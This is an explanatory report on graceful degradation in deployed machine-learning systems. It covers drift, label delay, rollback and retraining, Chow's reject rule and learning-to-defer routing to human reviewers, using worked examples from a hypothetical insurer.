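# Graceful degradation of AI systems: human review as an alternative to retraining or withdrawal

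## What it means for a deployed model to fail, and the possible responses

Graceful degradation is a system's ability to keep working after a fault, at reduced speed, scope or automation. In an AI system that decides insurance claims or screens card payments, it can mean that people take over the decisions the model has started to get wrong. Those people, together with the staffing, software and rules for handing cases over to them, are the system's human fallback.

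When a deployed model begins to fail, the operator has several possible responses, including using human review, repairing the model (for instance, by retraining it on newer data), and withdrawing it from some or all of its work. The right choice depends heavily on what has gone wrong and how soon the operator can find out.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "graceful degradation" comes from fault-tolerant computing, a field whose name dates from the mid-1960s, according to Parhami's *From Defects to Failures* (1988). Its engineers wanted machines that would keep working when parts failed. *An application-oriented multiprocessing system* (Keeley, 1967) describes an early example, the IBM 9020, which the US Federal Aviation Administration had chosen for air traffic control. When a part malfunctioned, an error-analysis program identified it and the system moved it into a separate maintenance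 subsystem, while the remaining parts continued handling air traffic.

Borgerson and Freitas (1975), in *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems*, analysed what makes two designs of computer crash. A standby-sparing computer keeps idle spares and swaps one in when a unit breaks. A gracefully degrading computer uses all its units from the start, and when one fails, the others reorganise and carry on, possibly with less capacity (Sumita, Shanthikumar and Masuda, *Analysis of Fault Tolerant Computer Systems*, 1985). Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, gave programmers a formal way to describe graceful degradation, in which a program has a family of specifications and has to meet a looser one when fewer constraints hold.

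Shelton and Koopman's *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (2002) illustrates graceful degradation with an elevator. The program that drives the motor normally gets the next floor from a dispatcher program. If the dispatcher fails, the drive program defaults to stopping at every floor, so passengers wait longer but still arrive. Shelton and Koopman also measure graceful degradation. A system of *n* components, each working or broken, has 2ⁿ possible configurations. They take the base-2 logarithm of the number of configurations in which the system is still useful, and divide it by *n*. The score ranges from 0 for a "brittle" system, which needs every component, to 1 for a system that stays useful with any component left.

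Their calculation assumes that a broken component goes silent, so the rest of the system can notice quickly. The analogy with AI gets difficult here, because a failing model keeps issuing answers in the same format and at the same speed, but more of them are wrong. Parhami's terminology covers this case, because a running system counts as failed if it no longer delivers what its users expect. Parhami also placed the remedy for outright failure in the organisation that uses the machine, which is roughly where human review takes place.

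Machine-learning researchers use the phrase in two ways. Some apply it to the model's own accuracy. Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, defines it as limiting the drop in performance as a model processes data further and further from its training data. The trouble is that neural networks often give wrong answers with high confidence on such data. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, propose a remedy that leaves the model itself alone and blends its prediction with a fallback prediction chosen in advance:

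p(y | x) = T(x) · p_model(y | x) + (1 − T(x)) · p_fallback(y | x)

The weight T(x) lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the input x looks less like the training data. On a very strange input, the output is almost entirely the fallback. When the task is to predict a number, the default fallback is the model's average prediction over its training data, with a wide margin of uncertainty. The system still answers the case automatically, but more cautiously.

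Others use "graceful degradation" to describe a system that passes a case to something safer when its model cannot give a trustworthy answer. SE-ML's *Design Hierarchical Fallback Architectures for Resilient ML Inference*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, describes a typical cascade: the main model, then a simpler or narrower model, then fixed rules, and finally a person. The rest of this report uses the term in this sense and focuses mostly on the person at the end of the cascade.

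The hand-over can also go wrong. *Lost in the Fallback* (2026) tested models that choose among options, one of which redirects the case to another process. Across three benchmarks, models that had recognised an input correctly could still fail to choose the fallback option when the rules required it. This supports SE-ML's advice to put the routing rule in ordinary software instead of leaving it to the model. When the case goes to a person, Microsoft's guidance for designers warns that the signal may be unclear or late, and that the person may not know how to take over or what to do afterwards.

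### How a deployed model fails

Many failures begin with drift, a change after deployment in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, that can make a model less accurate. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) divides changes in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs X and correct answers Y, into three kinds. A claims model at an insurance company can illustrate them.

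In covariate drift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a hailstorm brings in thousands of claims for dented roofs, which were rare in the training data. Accuracy may or may not fall, depending on how well the model handles roofs.

In concept drift, the relation between inputs and correct answers, P(Y | X), changes. Suppose a court rules that a standard policy covers a type of water damage that insurers used to refuse. The claims look the same as before, but the model's answers to some of them are now wrong.

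Label shift is a change in P(Y), the frequency of each correct answer. As *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out, this alone changes the overall error rate whenever a model's error rate differs between classes. Suppose a fraud model misclassifies 2% of honest claims and 30% of fraudulent ones. If fraud rises from 1% to 5% of all claims, the overall error rate rises from about 2.3% to 3.4%, although the model is as accurate as before on each kind of claim.

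Corrupted data looks similar to concept drift but is caused by a fault upstream of the model. For example, a repair shop's software might start sending costs in cents instead of dollars. The observed inputs change, but the relation the model should learn does not. Sadeghian and colleagues conclude that the operator should not adapt the model to such data, since retraining would only fit the model to the fault. A detector that tracks only the error rate may not distinguish corrupted data from concept drift, for which adapting the model is the right response.

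A model can also fail without drift if it violates a control, which is a check or limit that a deployed model must satisfy, such as a maximum error rate. An auditor may discover that the model has refused too many valid claims from one region since its first day, or the company may tighten the limit. In both cases, the claims and the model are unchanged. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore separates functionality monitoring (whether a system still works as intended) from compliance monitoring (whether it adheres to the relevant laws, standards and controls). Retraining on newer data is a natural response to drift, but there is no particular reason to expect it to fix a model that also broke the limit on the old data.

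### What monitoring can show at once, and what has to wait

To count a model's errors, an operator needs labels, the correct answers for past cases. The time between a model's output and the arrival of its label, called label delay, varies widely by field. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives delays of days or weeks for card fraud (customers first have to notice and report a charge), months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions. The EU AI Act requires operators to monitor high-risk systems continuously, but in these fields much of the outcome data does not exist yet.

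Sadeghian and colleagues describe the situation as two clocks. Measures that an operator can compute from the inputs alone are current at the present moment, *t*, while those that need correct answers are current only up to *t* − τ, where τ is the label delay. Accuracy needs correct answers, so any comparison of accuracy between an old model and its replacement is also delayed by τ. With a delay of 90 days, the newest accuracy figure describes decisions from three months ago.

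An operator can see today whether the inputs have shifted, whether a field is full of impossible values, whether the model is approving more claims than usual, and what its confidence scores look like. These scores are meant to show how likely each output is to be correct. If the system has a fallback, the operator can also count how often cases reach it. SE-ML treats a rising rate as a sign of drift.

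On the available evidence, these signals are a poor substitute for labels. Practitioners use them when labels are unavailable, despite their weak correlation with real losses in performance, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry writing, notes that methods which compare data distributions also raise false alarms about shifts that don't harm performance. Missing a harmful shift is a more serious problem. Solozobov injected drift into a dataset of about 590,000 transactions and simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without labels. A combination of label-free signals detected covariate drift and mixed drift every time, but never detected concept drift when the inputs stayed the same. A better detector of the same type would not have helped, because if P(X) doesn't change, the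 inputs contain no information about the drift.

Corrupted data is often easier to detect, because implausible values, such as a three-million-dollar roof repair, can be spotted without labels. Label shift is somewhere in between. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites black box shift estimation, a method for estimating the size of a label shift from unlabelled data. It uses the mix of answers the model now gives and the errors the model made on earlier labelled data, and it assumes that each class still looks the way it used to.

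In all other cases the operator has to wait for labels, and the wait can make an alarm too late to be useful. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a detector that raises an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, drops more than 5% from its baseline. With instant labels, the alarm came shortly after the degradation began. A one-week delay in labels postponed the alarm by several time steps of about 1.7 days each. With a one-month delay, there was no alarm during the simulation, which covered about 34 days.

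Some labels never arrive. For example, an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may not find out unless the claimant objects, so its own decisions help determine which cases get labels. Paying people to check a random sample of recent outputs avoids both this selection and the delay in waiting for labels, but it takes up the reviewers' time, and they make mistakes of their own.

### The responses

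One complaint from participants in the 2025 workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report was that it is unclear what the plan is once a monitor finds an anomaly. Research on drift has tended to assume that the operator should retrain the model when a detector fires. Sadeghian and colleagues add that the operator can instead raise an alert and keep the current model running under closer watch, or roll back to an earlier version. US bank supervisors also name recalibration in their non-binding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

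Recalibration means correcting the confidence scores, or the threshold that depends on them, without changing the model's predictions. It is worth having as a separate option because calibration, the match between confidence scores and actual accuracy, tends to degrade faster than accuracy when data shift (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). The same paper cites a result in which as few as 50 labelled examples restored most of the calibration.

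The scheme of Sadeghian and colleagues does not include human review. Their alert notifies a person, but the model still makes every decision. The table adds human review and the two forms of withdrawal. The speeds are rough estimates that assume the operator has prepared for the response.

| Response | Speed | What it needs | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running, monitor more closely | Immediate | Signals that do not depend on labels, and someone to act on them | Everything; errors continue at the current rate |
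| Recalibrate | Hours to days once labels exist | A small labelled sample from after the change | The predictions, which are wrong as often as before |
| Route doubtful cases to people | Minutes with reviewers on hand, weeks or months if the operator must hire | Enough competent reviewers, and a way to pick out the wrong outputs | The model, and any error in a case that no person sees |
| Roll back | Minutes to hours | A stored earlier version that still suits today's cases | Any change in the world that the earlier version also predates |
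| Retrain | Days to months, longer with a long label delay | Enough correct labels from after the change, and tests before release | Decisions made in the meantime |
| Withdraw in part | Minutes to hours | Knowledge of which cases the fault affects, and a substitute for those | The model, and any fault outside the chosen boundary |
| Withdraw fully | Minutes to switch off | A substitute for all of the model's work | The model; the backlog too, if the substitute is slower |

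Rollback and routing are easy to confuse because both replace the model with something older or simpler. As SE-ML explains, rollback replaces the model for all future cases after a sustained decline, while a fallback acts on a single case as it comes in. Rollback therefore suits a bad update, but it does little about the court ruling on water damage, because the earlier version was trained on even older data.

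Retraining can teach the model the new rule, but it needs claims that somebody has decided correctly under that rule, and on the first day there are none. The responses are therefore usually combined, with people reviewing claims while the model is repaired. The insurer could begin by sending every water-damage claim to a reviewer, a partial withdrawal that keeps the model's wrong decisions from going out in the meantime. The reviewers' decisions also serve as labels for retraining, and they arrive within days instead of months, although they include any mistakes the reviewers make. Once there are enough labels, the insurer retrains the model. It gives the new version a small share of the claims first (a canary release) and, as the results come in, cuts back the reviewing, which would otherwise continue indefinitely.

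### An example in numbers

The following example compares the financial cost of the responses for a hypothetical insurer, using invented figures. The insurer's model decides 10,000 claims a day. An error costs $200, a human review costs $10, and reviewers err on 5% of the cases they examine. The model's confidence scores sort the claims into three bands, and two drifts, "visible drift" and "hidden drift", raise the errors from 400 a day to 1,000.

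| Band | Claims a day | Normal errors | Errors under visible drift | Errors under hidden drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (high confidence) | 7,000 | 1% (70) | 2% (140) | 8% (560) |
| B | 2,000 | 5% (100) | 13% (260) | 10% (200) |
| C (low confidence) | 1,000 | 23% (230) | 60% (600) | 24% (240) |
| All claims | 10,000 | 4% (400) | 10% (1,000) | 10% (1,000) |

The errors cost $80,000 on a normal day and $200,000 a day under either drift, so going without an effective response costs an extra $120,000 a day, or $3.6 million over 30 days.

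An insurer that waited for its labels and computed overall accuracy would get the same figure under both drifts, but the errors fall in different places. Under visible drift, 370 of the 600 additional errors are in band C, among claims whose low scores already mark them as doubtful. Under hidden drift, 490 of the 600 are in band A, among the claims that look safest. Neither drift would show up in a chart of confidence scores, because the number of claims in each band stays the same; "visible" means only that low scores still point to the claims most likely to be wrong. A team that already reviewed all of band C every day would be used to finding about 230 wrong outputs. Under hidden drift it would find about 240, while under visible drift it would find roughly 600 and probably raise the alarm by the evening.

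## How outputs are chosen for human review

For the insurer in the example, band C is a natural place to start human review, because the model normally makes the most mistakes there. But the insurer can't tell from this whether those reviews are worth their price, or whether people should review band B as well. Reviews cost money and reviewers make mistakes too, so reviewing more claims can raise both the insurer's costs and its number of errors.

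### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, solved a version of this problem in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957; reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). Chow studied machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Worn print made some characters ambiguous, so the machine could reject a character instead of identifying it.

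Chow gave each outcome a cost: w_c for a correct reading, w_r for a rejection and w_m for a misreading, normally the largest of the three. If the machine's best guess has a probability p of being wrong, accepting it costs (1 − p)·w_c + p·w_m on average, while rejecting it costs w_r. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

p > (w_r − w_c) / (w_m − w_c)

When a person takes over the rejected cases, w_r has to cover both the price of the review and the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. A correct decision costs the insurer nothing, so with its $200 errors, $10 reviews and 5% reviewer error rate, a claim should go to a reviewer when

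p × 200 > 10 + 0.05 × 200

which is when p exceeds 10%. This is the insurer's routing threshold, the estimated chance of error above which an output goes to a person. On a normal day only band C, with an error rate of 23%, is above it.

The table shows what happens if the insurer reviews more or less than this. It treats every claim as average for its band and counts the reviewers' errors along with the model's. Coverage is the share of claims that the model decides without human review.

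| Bands reviewed | Coverage | Errors, normal day | Cost, normal day | Errors, visible drift | Cost, visible drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 400 | $80,000 | 1,000 | $200,000 |
| C | 90% | 220 | $54,000 | 450 | $100,000 |
| B and C | 70% | 220 | $74,000 | 290 | $88,000 |
| All | 0% | 500 | $200,000 | 500 | $200,000 |

On a normal day, reviewing band C costs $10,000 and cuts the errors there from 230 to 50, which lowers the total cost from $80,000 to $54,000. Adding band B costs another $20,000 and doesn't reduce the number of errors, because the reviewers and the model both get 5% of those claims wrong. Reviewing every claim is worse than reviewing none, even before counting the reviewers' pay, because the reviewers would make 500 errors and the model makes 400.

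Under visible drift, the model's error rate in band B rises from 5% to 13%, above the unchanged 10% threshold. An insurer that kept reviewing only band C would halve its costs, from $200,000 to $100,000 a day. Adding band B would save another $12,000 a day, but only if the insurer could find enough people to triple the number of reviews to 3,000 a day.

Dividing the inequality by the cost of an error makes it easier to see what the rule depends on. If q is the reviewer's chance of error, r the price of a review and L the cost of an error, a claim should go to a person when

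p − q > r / L

In the example, r / L is 0.05, so a reviewer is worth paying only if they reduce the chance of error by more than five percentage points. If reviewers got 8% or more of band B wrong, reviewing it would not pay even under visible drift. The threshold drops to 5.5% for a claim where an error would cost $2,000, and rises to 25% where an error would cost $50. It never falls below q, however expensive errors are, because a reviewer who is more likely than the model to be wrong is not worth paying. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in this general form, with a rejection cost c(x) that can differ for each case x.

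### The trade-off between coverage and errors

An operator can always lower the model's share of errors by giving it fewer cases, but the returns diminish. Chow described the relation between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) points out that the slope of the curve relating them equals the threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold slightly from 20%, the cases that move to review have about a 20% chance of error, so every hundred of them removes about 20 model errors. For the insurer, review removes 230 model errors per thousand claims in band C, 50 per thousand in band B and 10 per thousand in band A. The insurer should stop where reviewing the next thousand claims would remove fewer than 100 errors.

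The shape of this curve matters as much as the overall error rate. Suppose a competitor's model also makes 400 errors a day, but has an error rate of 4% in every band. No claim would be above the 10% threshold, and human review could not improve on the model at any level of coverage. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will work with a human fallback. The organisers of a 1992 US conference on reading census forms collected confidence data as well as answers from more than 25 organisations. *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992) fitted a three-parameter curve to the results for handwritten digits.

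Chow also noted in 1970 that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone. If the model's probabilities are right, an operator who knows how many cases exceed each threshold can add up their chances of error without waiting for any labels. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972) proposed using this method to test a model on unlabelled cases, but found that it underestimated the actual error rate when the model's parameters were estimated from data, as they always are in practice.

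### Setting the threshold on held-out data

The rule depends on the probability of error, which a confidence score is only meant to indicate. To find the score that corresponds to a 10% chance of error, the operator can take a sample of labelled cases not used in training and sort them by score. The operator then calculates the coverage, number of errors and total cost at each possible cut-off, and chooses the cut-off with the lowest total cost. A second held-out sample is useful for checking the result, since the best of many cut-offs on one sample will tend to look better than it is.

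Training data cannot do this job because a model has partly memorised it. Foley (1972) showed this with two classes of random data drawn from the same distribution, so no classifier could get below a 50% error rate on new cases. Even with three training examples per class for every input feature, the error rate on the training data was only about 35%.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls, so the scores don't have to be accurate everywhere. If the insurer believes that band A has an error rate of 3% when it is really 1%, it will make the same decisions, because both rates are below the 10% threshold. Close to the threshold, though, even a reasonable sample can fail to show which side the error rate is on. Suppose the insurer labels 200 claims from band B after visible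 drift and finds 26 errors. The observed error rate is 13%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 18%, so the true rate could be above or below 10%.

Errors in the estimated probabilities also weaken the case for a single threshold. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's rule then no longer gives the best trade-off, and separate thresholds for each class can do better, as they did on a set of remote-sensing images. An insurer could, for example, set one threshold for approvals and another for refusals. An organisation can also start from the number of reviews its staff can handle. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that limit the share of rejected cases, including one that minimises cost within that limit. A team that can review 1,500 claims a day could take the 1,500 with the lowest scores, which only requires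 the scores to rank the claims correctly.

Conformal methods add a mathematical guarantee to the use of held-out data. In the most common version, the operator scores the model's error on each of n labelled cases, for instance as one minus the probability it assigned to the correct answer. The operator sorts the scores from smallest to largest and, for a permitted miss rate α, uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. For a new case, the system keeps every answer whose score is no larger than the cut-off. This set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. If only one answer is left, the system can issue it automatically, and if there are several or none, the case goes to a person.

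The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, but it assumes the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally probable. The new case is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it rarely lands among the worst. Drift breaks this assumption. After the court ruling on water damage, new claims are no longer exchangeable with claims labelled under the old rule, so the guarantee does not cover them.

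Even without drift, the guarantee applies to the average over all cases, not to the cases the model decides alone. Suppose the insurer sets α at 5% and the system issues a single answer for 9,000 of its 10,000 daily claims. On average, up to 500 sets a day may omit the correct answer, and all 500 may be among those 9,000, for an error rate of 5.6%. An insurer that wants to limit errors among automated decisions should measure them directly. If 1,000 randomly chosen held-out claims above the cut-off contain 10 errors, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.7%, again provided that future claims resemble the sample.

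### Learning to defer

So far we have assumed that reviewers have the same error rate on every claim. Real reviewers find some claims harder than others, and the harder claims may or may not be the ones that are hard for the model.

On an insurance claim with blurred photographs, the model might have a 30% chance of error and a reviewer a 28% chance. A review would cost $10 but reduce the expected cost of errors by only $4. On another claim, where the policy contains an unusual clause, the model might have a 9% chance of error and an experienced reviewer only a 1% chance, so a $10 review would reduce that expected cost by $16. Routing by confidence with a 10% threshold would make the wrong choice on both claims, sending the blurred photographs to a person and leaving the unusual clause to the model.

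Learning to defer is a family of methods that train a router to compare the model with the person. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, trace its modern form to Madras and colleagues (2018) and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020). The system has a classifier h and a router r. If r(x) = 0 the classifier decides case x, and if r(x) = 1 a person does, giving the answer m. With y as the correct answer, the aim is to minimise the error rate of the two together:

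E[(1 − r(x))·1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x)·1{m ≠ y}]

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. The best possible router defers to the person when their chance of being right about x is at least the probability of the model's most likely answer. If reviews cost money, the person's chance must be higher by a margin, which for the insurer is again five percentage points. This is Chow's rule with a separate q for each case.

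An algorithm cannot minimise this error rate by gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, because each term jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag's solution was to give the classifier an extra output, "defer", which competes with the ordinary answers. For each training case, the loss is

−log p_y − 1{m = y}·log p_defer

where p_y and p_defer are the probabilities that the network gives to the correct answer and to deferring. Training therefore makes "defer" more likely only on cases that the person got right. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, work out what an ideal network would learn. If η is the true probability of an answer and α is the person's chance of being right, the outputs become η / (1 + α) for that answer and α / (1 + α) for "defer". With η at 80% for the best answer and α at 95%, these are 0.41 and 0.49, so the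 system defers.

When there are several reviewers, the system has a separate "defer" output for each, which can distort training. Montreuil and colleagues show that having several reviewers who are right about the same case multiplies the size of the training updates. An earlier remedy, rewarding only one correct reviewer per case, can teach the system to ignore specialists in rare cases. Their method estimates each reviewer's accuracy separately from the class probabilities. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, it did better than Mozannar and Sontag's loss in all 36 matched comparisons.

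The main practical obstacle to learning to defer is data. It requires the correct answer for each case, as ordinary training does, and also the answer the human reviewer would have given. An insurer whose staff have only reviewed band C has no evidence of how well they would do on bands A and B, and would have to send them a sample from those bands.

Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, try to reduce this requirement. Their system uses a few of an expert's past answers to predict whether the expert would be right on other cases, then adds those predictions to the training data. The smallest number of labelled examples tested was 20 per expert, and as the number grew, the deferral system's performance quickly approached that of a system trained on complete expert answers. But the ten experts were synthetic. On the 10-class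 image datasets, each was always right about eight classes and always wrong about the other two, a much simpler pattern than a real reviewer's mistakes. The method also still required correct answers for the whole training set.

This makes learning to defer hard to introduce in the middle of a failure. If the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, training the router requires new labels, as retraining the model does, and also the reviewers' answers to the new cases. A router trained before the change has learned where people did better than the model at that time.

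### When the experts themselves change

Most research on learning to defer assumes that the expert is always available and that their accuracy stays constant. Two papers from 2026 drop this assumption, though they mostly use simulated experts.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns as cases arrive, while the available experts and their skills change. The system finds out only whether the action it chose was right, so if it defers to one expert, it doesn't learn what the others would have said. The algorithm keeps a score for every class and every expert, and usually chooses the class or available expert with the highest score, but sometimes it chooses at random to gather information. Under certain assumptions, its total loss over T cases exceeds that of the best fixed policy in hindsight by an amount that grows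 at most in proportion to T^(2/3), so the average excess per case shrinks towards zero.

The main experiment used 100,000 news articles in four categories and three simulated experts. Each expert began with perfect accuracy on two categories and guessed on the rest. Their specialities gradually moved to other categories, and their availability fluctuated. The system's accuracy rose during the experiment, and it mostly consulted experts on articles they could classify. Dang and colleagues show these results as curves, without a numerical comparison to another method.

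They do give such a comparison for experts who don't change, using blurry, noisy images and experts built from real people's labels with errors added. Their method was right 65.2% of the time, against 61.5% for a baseline that deferred to a random expert whenever the classifier's confidence was below 50%. However, their method sent about 95% of the images to experts, compared with 55% for the baseline. For the insurer, 95% would mean about 9,500 reviews a day. The system's random actions would also be hard to justify to someone whose claim it refused. With the settings in the news experiment, it acts at random half the time for the first 400 cases and still about 3% of the time at the 100,000th.

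Mou and colleagues consider an expert whose accuracy changes during a working session, for instance because of fatigue. In one version of their method, a recurrent neural network (a network that carries information from one step to the next) tracks the sequence of cases and whether the expert was right when last consulted. The table compares this version with a baseline, ordinary learning to defer, trained on the same data without information about time. For X-rays, the measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

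| Task | Simulated expert | Baseline | Recurrent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images, accuracy | Sharp decline late in the session | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Everyday images, accuracy | Temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Everyday images, accuracy | Early improvement, later decline | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, AUROC | Radiologist's week, general cohort | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, AUROC | Radiologist's week, emergency cohort | 0.774 | 0.806 |
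| Hate speech, accuracy | Steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech, accuracy | Warm-up, then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Hate speech, accuracy | Improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

The three experts for everyday images are modelled on the accuracy of real annotators. When Mou and colleagues replayed 200 actual answers from each annotator, the gains were similar at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance. This is the paper's best evidence that the method can work with real people. But the three annotators were unusual, because they came from the only 18 of the dataset's 2,571 people whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their session.

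The X-ray results are even further from ordinary work. The simulated radiologist's weekly pattern comes from a study of real reports, but at a realistic scale the changes were too small to affect which cases the system should defer. Mou and colleagues therefore amplified them and describe the result as a stress test. On this evidence, a radiologist's normal fatigue may not justify a more complicated router.

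The method also suits a failing model poorly, because it assumes that the task stays the same and only the expert changes. When the expert starts making more mistakes, the system gives more cases to the model, which is sensible if the model is sound. But if the model has drifted too, for example after the court ruling on water damage, a router relying on the model's old performance could take claims away from a tired reviewer even if the reviewer is still more accurate. Mou and colleagues warn that their system can reduce human oversight in this way when the model is wrong, and recommend that experts remain able to override it.

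## When confidence scores cannot be trusted

Nearly every routing method described so far needs an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong, and that estimate usually comes from the model itself. When the model drifts, its confidence scores can become unreliable along with its answers, and people may then review the wrong cases.

### How a model can get worse and stay confident

A neural network that sorts cases into classes usually produces one number, a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

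p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The confidence score is usually the highest of these probabilities. If the insurer's model gives a claim a logit of 1 for "approve" and 5 for "refuse", it refuses the claim with a score of 98%.

The decision and its confidence score are calculated using only the claim and the model's fixed parameters. So after the court ruling on water damage, the same claim still gets a refusal with 98% confidence, although the right answer has changed.

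Unfamiliar inputs can raise confidence scores as well as lower them. The softmax score depends on the gaps between the logits, and a claim unlike any in the training data can still produce a large gap. If an unusually large repair bill doubled both logits, to 2 and 10, the score would rise to 99.97%. Dymond distinguishes between uncertainty caused by randomness in the data and uncertainty caused by a lack of relevant training data. A softmax score can be low when a claim is ambiguous between two familiar answers, yet not reflect a lack of training data at all.

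### Inflated scores, damaged rankings and confident errors

Unreliable confidence scores are easiest to handle when they are too high but still rank cases in roughly the right order. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) gives an extreme example, comparing a model's stated chances of resolving 87 open mathematical conjectures with its results. The average stated chance was 62%, but the model resolved nine conjectures, or 10%. The AUROC was still 0.71, so a resolved conjecture usually had a higher stated chance than an unresolved one. The model resolved two of the 42 conjectures to which it gave a 50–59% chance, and three of the eight to which it gave 80–89%.

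An operator can correct inflated scores by moving the threshold or recalibrating, once it has labels from after the change. (A later section compares this with retraining.) The insurer is in roughly this position under visible drift, where the three bands keep their order and adding band B to the reviews is worthwhile.

Moving the threshold helps much less if the ranking of answers by confidence is damaged. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with a perfect ranking, which would put every wrong answer below every right one. After either drift, the insurer's model makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 claims, so a perfect ranking would put all the errors in the 1,000 lowest-scoring claims. Those claims actually contain 600 errors under visible drift and 240 under hidden drift. A random choice of 1,000 claims would contain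 about 100.

Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can't fix this, because the model still decides the same cases at any given coverage. Temperature scaling, a popular method that divides all the logits by a constant, can reorder cases slightly when there are more than two classes. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on images from 100 classes, it improved calibration but hardly narrowed the gap to a perfect ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap the most.

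A model's confidence scores can also get worse at ranking its errors without being poorly calibrated. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) studies two "typed decision models", Jev and Laya, which take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. It cites a test of Jev on Indonesian regional languages in which the model's calibration error didn't grow, but its ranking of its own errors got worse.

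The hardest errors for a router to catch are those with the highest scores. In one of Brom and Weigang's tests, Jev returned a probability that rounded to 1.00 for 728 of 1,000 Portuguese requests, and four of those answers were wrong. No threshold on the score could separate the four from the other 724. Brom and Weigang also searched for the typos most damaging to a version of Laya they had fine-tuned. A single typo was enough to change 27.5% of 200 Portuguese decisions. The decisions that typos changed had a median probability of 0.9999 before the attack. Random typos are much less harmful, but the experiment shows that a score close to 1 doesn't mean a decision is robust.

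### The hidden drift in numbers

When the insurer's drift is hidden, most of the new errors fall in band A, where the error rate rises from 1% to 8%. The table compares each review policy's daily cost under hidden and visible drift.

| Bands reviewed | Reviews a day | Cost, visible drift | Errors, hidden drift | Cost, hidden drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $200,000 | 1,000 | $200,000 |
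| C | 1,000 | $100,000 | 810 | $172,000 |
| B and C | 3,000 | $88,000 | 710 | $172,000 |
| All | 10,000 | $200,000 | 500 | $200,000 |

If reviewers check only band C, 560 errors remain in band A and 200 in band B, and the reviewers make 50 themselves. These 810 errors cost $162,000, and the reviews cost $10,000. Reviewing band B as well avoids another 100 errors, worth $20,000, but the extra reviews also cost $20,000. Routing can therefore save at most $28,000 a day, compared with $112,000 under visible drift, although the overall error rate is 10% in both cases.

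Even the $28,000 overstates how much the reviews protect the insurer from hidden drift, because reviewing band C already saved $26,000 on a normal day. The reviews therefore offset only $2,000 of the $120,000 a day that hidden drift adds. Under visible drift, the same reviews offset $74,000.

A better threshold wouldn't help. Reviewing all of band A would cost $70,000 and prevent 210 errors, saving $42,000, so the insurer would lose money even if it knew the exact error rate in every band. Band A's 8% error rate is an average over 560 wrong decisions and 6,440 right ones, and the insurer can't use the score to tell them apart. To do better, it needs another way to find the wrong ones, or it has to repair or withdraw the model.

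### Measurements after a change in the data

Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They group the outputs by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight. A model whose outputs all score 90% but are right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.10. Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse under dataset shift, as *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts.

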